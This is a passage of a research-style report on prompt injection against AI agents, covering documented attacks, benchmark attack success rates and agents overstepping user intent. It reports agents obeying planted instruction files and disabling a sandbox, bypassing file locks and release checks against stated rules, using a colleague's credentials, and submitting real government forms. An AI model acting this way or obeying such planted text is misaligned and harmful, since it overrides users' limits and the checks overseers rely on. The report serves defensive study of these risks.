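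Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that can connect to its user's Gmail account, by sending it an email with a hidden instruction. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus began to follow the instruction before a security check interrupted it and alerted the user. In a later attempt, Manus gave the warning only after running the researchers' code. The code was a harmless one-line statement and ran on a server, not on the user's computer. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says that the attack no longer works.

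Check Point Research found several flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's settings files. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, one setting ran an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, and another file started a malicious tool server without a warning. Neither flaw depended on the model obeying any text. A separate flaw could send the developer's session through the attacker's server and expose login keys. The vendor has since fixed all of these flaws.

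Check Point also looked for weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited. Among about 46,500 published software packages, it found 428 that accidentally included a Claude Code settings file. About 33 of those files held working login keys. Check Point also found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 tool servers it examined.

Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn AI coding agents can be manipulated through hidden skill files* reports that the security company Snyk audited nearly 4,000 skills for the assistant OpenClaw and found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of them. Such an issue can result from a skill writer's carelessness, so these figures measure exposure, not the number of attackers or victims.

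### Test code on other companies' machines

Two research teams tested whether agents already in use at other organisations would run code the teams had supplied. Tenet used a fake bug report. A coding agent that read the report while investigating the problem treated its text as an instruction and installed a package that Tenet controlled. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code. By the end of the trial on 17 June 2026, Tenet had also identified 2,388 organisations that it considered exposed. The trial shows that the attack works in practice, but not that anyone was harmed, because Tenet's package was for validation. A malicious package could have run with each developer's permissions.

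The second team, at an Israeli start-up, studied llms.txt files, which many companies publish to help AI systems find their way around a website. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes how the researchers collected 8,265 of these files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of these files, 120 pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers planted no instructions, but registered a few of the names and supplied packages that only contacted their server.

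The first reply came within an hour. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that it came from a Fortune 500 company and that several dozen more followed. The agents that ran the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

A file on clerk.com mistakenly contained an instruction for agents to run a package that did not exist. An unknown person registered the package name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since corrected the mistake, and nobody has established whether any machine was infected.

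The company wrote the instruction in good faith, and the attacker only took over the package name it mentioned. Checking who owns a package before installing it would help more here than filtering for injected text.

### Planted instructions on the live web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for phrases typical of known injections, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

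The remaining instructions were mainly pranks, requests for AI systems to stay away, guidance on summarising a page, and attempts to promote a business. A few tried to steal data or delete a visitor's files. Google judged those to be mostly experiments by individual website owners and saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, detections of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not say how many pages that rise represents.

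For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most of the instructions came from a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The aims included disrupting AI systems, manipulating reputations, protecting content and detecting bots. In controlled tests on such pages, 13 models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text.

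Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers findings from Google and the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for agents. With injected instructions on one page in 100,000, this seems an overstatement for an agent that visits pages at random. But attackers choose where to put their text, and a single comment on a popular page could reach many agents. Google's survey left out most social media, and neither survey covered private email. Both counted instructions on pages and did not count how many agents followed them in ordinary use.

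More recent reports describe attackers seeking money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Both reports are evidence of intent, but the existence of these websites does not show that any agent has sent money.

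### Attacks aimed at real users

In the best-described attack on a user's own machine, a coding agent was working in a downloads folder that held a malicious instruction file. The security company Forever Security published the case on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The company's software had stopped a customer's agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. The instruction to install it was in a file named AGENTS.md, the standard name for a project's instructions to coding agents.

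Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that the location matters because a website can save a file there without a click or permission from the user. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. npm has since removed the package.

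Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration in which a web page delivered a harmless file. This confirms that the route is possible, but not that the attacker used it. The customer's case is good evidence of a real attempt, but not of a loss, because the software blocked the installation.

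Forever Security then measured how often the attack worked without its software. Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts when the researchers started it in the folder and gave it any task. It also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the program too. Most of these tests used a stand-in that only opened a calculator. The researchers ran the actual malware once, in isolation.

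Claude Code was harder to redirect. The researchers wrote a different file for it, to send the agent's traffic through their server and capture the user's login token. This worked about half the time. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code within the same session. These are a vendor's own figures on two products, and no one has independently replicated them.

According to the company's customer data, about half of its customers run a coding agent in the downloads folder at least sometimes. Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. The company monitors coding agents, so its customers probably use them more than most people do, and the share among computer users in general must be much lower.

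Criminals have also begun targeting the AI assistants that summarise people's email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. Each message carried a dangerous attachment and hidden text meant to make the recipient's assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice email was designed to add a false task to the summary, asking an employee to change a supplier's payment details.

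This attack works even if the assistant has no permission to send or delete anything. The assistant only has to read the mail and write a misleading summary, which the person then acts on. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the coverage names no victims.

Attackers have also used project files to target coding tools. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for Cursor in a folder labelled as a coding challenge, which suggests that the targets were job applicants. When someone opened the project, the file caused hidden code to be downloaded. Security products missed the file for several days after it was first submitted to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it already tracked. The evidence of the attacker's intent is therefore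 unusually strong, but the attack relied on the settings file, not on a model following instructions in text.

The maintainer of a code library planted an instruction in it telling agents to delete all the code. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code stopped the attack. A rule to trust a project's own maintainers would not have helped, because the attacker was the maintainer.

ETN reports that a single operator used Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. The operator's 1,088 typed commands led the AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The incident was damaging and involved an agent and an instruction file, but under the definition used here it is misuse by a user rather than prompt injection, because the operator was the agent's user and had written the instructions.

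### The dispute over trusted folders

Vendors and researchers disagree about who is responsible when a user tells a tool to trust a folder and something in that folder attacks the user. The dispute became public in October 2026 with another set of findings from Forever Security. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports flaws in the small browsers inside those four coding tools and Claude Desktop. Developers use these browsers to preview pages from their projects.

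In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the attack began with a malicious project. When the developer asked the assistant to set it up, the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. Once the developer clicked the link, the page itself could read files anywhere on the computer. On the researchers' machine, it collected server login keys and other credentials and sent them out.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports. Both pointed to Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project before they work in it. A reasonable argument for this position is that a trusted project can often run its own code, which could read the same files without any flaw in the browser.

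Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the tools are unusable on a project the developer has not trusted, so everyone accepts the trust prompt. In practice, he said, "that prompt provides zero protection to the user." He gave no figures for how many people accept, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful.

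The design of the products also weakens the vendors' argument. VS Code and Claude Desktop already tried to limit a project's page to reading its own folder, and the attack broke that limit. Anthropic also accepted as valid a Noma Security report on this issue, filed one day after the Forever Security report it had declined. Unless the two reports differed in substance, the trust prompt can't have been enough to make a report invalid.

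OpenAI had not replied to Forever Security's report of 27 July. Neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix by 29 October.

The downloads case exposes a further weakness in trusting a folder. Codex follows an instruction file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts the downloads folder once the user has worked there. That trust then covers files that arrive months later. Yet Weizman and his colleague Omer Samet said OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Asking again when a new instruction file appears would at least limit the user's approval to what they had seen, though it would add another prompt for people to click through.

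GitHub and Cursor fixed the other two flaws. GitHub corrected a bug that let a page display a false web address in Copilot's browser. In Cursor, a page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent asked the user to approve the command with a single keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever Security reported it.

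### The main cases compared

A dash means that no vendor response is known.

| Evidence | Product and date | Entry point | Access | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 | Web page | Desktop and command line | Agent ran the researcher's command | — |
| Demonstration | ChatGPT Atlas, early 2026 | Web page or embedded frame | Content from other sites | Text passed from one site to another | OpenAI declined the report |
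| Exposure only | Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, early 2026 | Web page or embedded frame | Content from other sites | No working injection found | Google acknowledged it; Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied |
| Demonstration | ChatGPT Atlas, August 2026 | Web page | Signed-in WhatsApp account | Message went to every contact | OpenAI said it had strengthened protections |
| Demonstration | Claude Code, June 2026 | Code repository | Developer's command line | Attacker could type commands remotely | — |
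| Demonstration | Codex, undated | Malicious code library | Project source code | Agent added a delay and hid the change | OpenAI saw no significant added risk |
| Fixed flaw | Manus, 2026 | Email | Gmail and a server | Harmless test code ran | Flaw fixed |
| Fixed flaw | Cursor, September 2026 | Web page | Developer's command line | Calculator opened after one approval | Flaw fixed on 1 October |
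| Disputed flaw | Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, July to October 2026 | Page in a trusted project | Files across the disk | Credentials left the test machine | Microsoft declined; OpenAI had not replied; Anthropic declined one report and accepted another |
| Field test | Coding agents at over 100 companies, June 2026 | Fake bug report | Developers' accounts | Test code ran; no harm shown | — |
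| Field test | Claude, Codex and Hermes, September 2026 | Companies' own llms.txt files | Command line on company networks | Test code ran; no harm shown | — |
| Attack on a real user | Codex, October 2026 | Instruction file in the downloads folder | Developer's command line | Security software blocked the installation | — |
| Attack on real users | Email assistants, October 2026 | Phishing email | Reading and summarising mail | Attempts found; no victim named | — |

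## How well agents resist prompt injection in tests

Researchers estimate how often prompt injection works by running many attacks against an agent in an artificial setting and calculating the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Published rates range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as an attempt or a success.

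### How a test is built

For *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built simulated office, chat, travel and banking applications filled with invented data. Each test case gives the agent an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The researchers plant an instruction where a stranger could have written it, such as in an email or on a web page. The instruction serves an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. After the run, a small program checks the simulated application to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the money was sent.

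Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same application, which produced 629 cases from 97 tasks and 27 goals. The test has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The researchers chose not to use a language model to judge the results, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

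AgentDojo also records how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that refused to read any email would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless. Most of the models in the 2024 study completed 10 to 25 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents from the UK's AI Security Institute, checks for overcaution by mixing 10 harmless tasks with 35 that contain an injection and measuring whether the agent raises false alarms on the harmless ones.

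Average success rates can hide large differences between cases. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o in AgentDojo's chat application succeeded 92% of the time. In the travel application, attacks that tried to make it book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal details never succeeded. Small changes in wording also affected the results. The basic attack worked on GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases, but in only 23.2% when it addressed the user by the wrong name.

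### Starting an attack and completing it

In the hotel case, the agent often carried out only half of the attacker's goal, which AgentDojo scores as a failure. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) separately measured whether the agent started to follow the attacker's instructions and whether it completed the attacker's goal. The tests used working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and Reddit, a forum. The attacker could post as an ordinary member but could not change the sites themselves. The attacker's 21 goals included deleting the user's project and adding the attacker as a project owner.

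An agent's measured resistance to prompt injection depends on whether failure means starting the attacker's task or completing it. OpenAI's o1 started the task in 85.7% of cases and completed it in 16.7%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet started it in 50.0% and completed it in 3.6%. Across all the agents tested, the rates ranged from 16% to 86% for starting and from 0% to 17% for completing.

Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability, since the agents followed the attacker's instructions but could not finish the task. A year earlier, Debenedetti and colleagues had similarly found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request and seeing whether it can complete it.

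If agents fail to complete an attacker's task only because they are clumsy, their completion rate will rise as they improve. For those early models, the rate at which they started the task was therefore the better warning. It is less useful as a measure of damage, since an agent that opens the attacker's link and then stops may have harmed nobody. Later results don't support a simple rule that more capable models are easier to hijack. A public competition in 2026 found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance.

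### What counts as an attempt

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that competition. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI developers, whose employees co-wrote the paper. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. For example, an agent checking for urgent email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

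Excluding duplicates, participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%. This rate excludes most of the attempts that had visibly failed, whereas the 3.2% rate also counts every rough draft.

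Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. However, the attack success rate averages beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so an expert with the same information could do better than the average. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may not match how people use them.

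Testers also choose whether to include attempts in which the agent never saw the planted text. In a late 2025 test of browser agents, Anthropic counted only the attacks each model encountered. This measures the model's resistance fairly but overstates a user's overall risk.

### One attempt or fifteen

After the competition, Gray Swan and its partners added 28 new scenarios and selected 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic published results on this set in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on safety tests released with the model. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

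| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed against Sol about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in scenarios where many attacks work, while in others even the fifteenth attempt has little chance.

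Anthropic helped to build this benchmark and published the comparison, which favours its own products. It ran the Claude models without additional safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards. That difference should help the competitors, so it can't explain Claude's lead. The use of a fixed set of attacks is a better reason for caution.

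### Attacks that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used attacks adapted to each defence, rather than fixed ones, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

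Two of the defences mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online competition, more than 500 participants collectively beat every scenario, while the fixed attack beat none. The researchers, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that an evaluation without adaptive attacks gives false reassurance.

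Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and tested each defence on its own. Commercial agents usually combine several defences, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for any current product. It is still a strong reason to doubt near-zero attack success rates based on old attacks.

Anthropic cites the paper as its reason for also testing Opus 5 against attackers that refine their attempts. The next table shows results with extended reasoning on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which scan tool results for planted instructions. The safeguard in the browser test was Anthropic's auto mode, which adds an automated check on the agent's actions.

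| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and in computer use. In coding, the attacker eventually succeeded in about a third of the scenarios, but in computer use, all the successes came from one scenario, where about 15 of 200 attempts worked. A user whose job resembles that scenario faces a risk of about 7.5% per attempt from this attacker, rather than the computer-use average of 0.54%.

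The tests also varied in how far the attacker adapted to the target. The coding attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, so its attacks were not adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic still considers the tests harsh, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. Those obstacles are smaller when an attacker can install the coding agent and practise on it.

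According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt on an agent working through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the later computer-use test also had 14 scenarios. If the scenarios were the same or similar, the number that an attacker could break without safeguards fell from 11 to 1 in about five months.

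A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. Without safeguards, 29.7% of injection attempts in the browser test succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. In the computer-use test, Mythos 5 had the lower rate, 0.82% compared with 2.25% for Sonnet 5, so a model's result on one kind of task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they don't all publish the same injection tests. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported tests on four kinds of task, while OpenAI reported tests on one, using known attacks. Google published none for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported results on AgentDojo.

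Academic studies can test several companies' models on the same scenarios, but they tend to cover older models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that injections diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or context could double the injections' success rate, which is another reason not to treat any single figure as precise.

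### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test used the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were publicly available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios and kept them from Anthropic. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details.

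Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran each product both with an automated reviewer and in a mode that lets the agent act without one. It ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting.

| Agent | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, three models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
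| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The Codex rates correspond to 42 successful attacks in 720 attempts with auto-review and 137 in 720 without it, a drop of more than two thirds. The same comparison is weak evidence about Claude Code's auto mode, because the average rate without it was already 0.09% over three models, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts. The zero rate with auto mode is mainly evidence that the Claude models resisted these particular attacks. The system card's browser test is better evidence for auto mode, because the rate for Opus 4.8 fell there from 31.5% to 0.08%.

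Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it in an announcement promoting auto mode. The company could not train on the scenarios because they were kept secret from it, but a sponsor still chooses what to commission and publish. Independent replication would be a better check on the results than arguing about Anthropic's motives.

The attacks also didn't adapt to the agents under test. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the comparison, and nobody spent the same effort on finding weaknesses in Opus 5 or Sol. Attacks developed on one Claude model might transfer more easily to its successors than to a rival's model, in which case the test would understate Claude's lead. But Anthropic may also have trained the later models to resist the kinds of attack that beat the older one, and the test would then overstate the lead.

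Both products used a generic browser connection that Trajectory Labs built. This made the comparison more even, but it left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measure of the underlying model, not of all the protections a user has. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that required using a browser through screenshots, so the missing protections could matter more for Codex.

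OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared on 7 August, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this could change the results. The 5.83% figure is for Codex version 0.144.5 and may not hold for the current version.

### What zero successes can rule out

Zero successes in a test do not mean a success rate of zero. The formula for repeated tries also gives the usual 95% upper bound, which is the success rate *p* at which *n* independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

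*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the bound is 0.42%. If the true success rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. Even at 0.42%, about 4,200 of every million agents that read an attack of this kind could carry it out.

The calculation assumes 720 independent attempts, but Trajectory Labs made 10 attempts in each of 72 scenarios. Runs of the same scenario are much more alike than runs of different scenarios. In the system card's computer-use test, for example, every success against Opus 5 came from a single scenario. If each scenario counts as one observation, the bound rises to 4.1% and applies to the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts.

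The higher bound is safer for a user who wants to know how an agent would handle an unfamiliar situation. Combining the results for the three Claude models doesn't lower it, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. Clustering also makes the Codex figure less certain than it looks, because the 42 successful attacks could have come from as few as five scenarios where the attack nearly always worked, or from 42 scenarios where it worked once each.

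Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger reported code execution in three or four of five runs against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Security Arsenal, 2026) gives the rate as 60–80%. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the zero, though the distinction makes little difference to a user whose computer runs hostile code.

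Auto mode's reviewer also did less well in a different test, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements, so it can't be relied on to catch everything the model lets through. The 7% is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because these attacks went straight to the reviewer, whereas an injection in the Trajectory Labs test first had to get past the model.

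The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the zero successful attacks in Anthropic's browser test with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because a test covers only some attacks and a full solution would have to stop all of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, similarly considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

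Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but he wants more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a routine part of a project. He is instead looking for a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

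## How an agent goes beyond what its user intended

A model that resists every planted instruction can still cause runaway automation. This can happen in several ways, and more than one can occur in the same task.

### Guesswork about a vague request

Every request leaves something out, and an agent has to guess what it is. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that an instruction guaranteed to match what a user wants would have to list every relevant limit and expectation. Nobody could write such an instruction, and ordinary language is useful because it doesn't require people to.

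In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" without saying which branches were old or whether the copies on the shared server counted, and the agent decided both itself. In another, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A similar name is weak evidence of ownership, and the job could have been a colleague's. In both cases, the agent could have settled this by asking the user.

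An agent may also have to guess whether the user wants it to do anything at all. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had three models continue them. Another model played the user and made up the computer's responses. In one version, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

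In one session, the user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek made the change and then reported that it was feasible. A human checker disagreed with the automated judge in three of ten sampled cases because the agent had made only trivial edits to comments or documentation.

### A false belief about what an action affects

The text and images in an agent's context rarely show who owns a file or who else depends on it, so the agent can make a sensible plan based on a wrong assumption. Anthropic logged an agent's attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database, the live database a service depends on. Anthropic calls this overeager, but an agent that mistook the live database for a test copy would have issued the same command.

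The clearest case of an agent mistaking the scope of its task occurred in a security exercise in January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine, thinking it was part of the exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it some. The model considered that the machine might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1% of the passages in its written reasoning.

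Anthropic later questioned the model about the attack. The model described the machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. Asking an agent whether it is sure is therefore a poor way to catch a mistake about scope, because its answer can depend on the same false belief as its action.

An agent can also be wrong about what a button does. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

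### A workaround for an obstacle

When a step fails, an agent can report the problem or look for another way to finish. In Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check, bypassing a protection for everyone else who used the system.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes more cases. Claude models got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model several times went to the government's website and submitted the real form after the practice version failed to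 open or the model closed it by accident.

Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence and says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The company was assessing its own incidents, though it also notified the government agencies involved.

Lim and Neo tested persistence by giving agents a task that required editing a locked file. The agents tried to unlock the file or get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra at first treated the lock as a fault, which was a reasonable interpretation. It then found a second lock, of a kind that is only set deliberately, and removed that too. It continued for 60 more messages without relocking the file or consulting the user.

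The researchers repeated the test with a project rule that forbade editing locked files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still tried to get around the lock in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, K3 acknowledged in its reasoning that the rule was "a hard constraint" and then concluded that it needed to work around it. Mistaking the lock for a fault can't explain that case. Moonshot has reported "excessive proactiveness" in K3 and suspects that training on long tasks caused it.

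### A credential that happens to work

A computer system checks whether a password or token is valid, but usually not why someone is using it. An agent that tries a credential it has found may therefore succeed without any sign that it has done something wrong. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, because someone may have issued them for a different task. In one incident in the company's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

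Lim and Neo cite a similar case from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running. When it stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job.

In a third test, Lim and Neo made the user's own login fail while a nearby file contained a named colleague's valid login. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek did so most often. These figures probably understate the tendency, because in some sessions the agent never found the colleague's login.

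In one session, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that switching to a colleague's account "might be risky", then decided in the next sentence to try it. It submitted the user's work under the colleague's name. The user objected to its use of the colleague's account and asked whether it could withdraw the submission. DeepSeek used the account again to withdraw it, although the user had also offered to deal with it later.

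### An instruction that drops out of the context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the program around it may replace the early part of the conversation with a summary. The summary is likely to keep the goal and the work done so far, but it may omit a restriction such as "don't delete anything until I've checked the list". The agent then continues without that restriction, while the user assumes it still applies.

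Two experiments suggest that one short passage can greatly change how an agent behaves. Lim and Neo's project rule stopped two of the three models from tampering with the locked file. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. With GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, the agent overstepped in 17.1% of tasks without the passage and in none with it. Neither experiment tested summaries, but losing an instruction halfway through a session could plausibly have a similar effect.

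A rule that stays in the context also gives the agent a chance to correct itself. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 tried to unlock the file, then reread the project rule and put its change in a different file. It could not have reread the rule if a summary had left it out.

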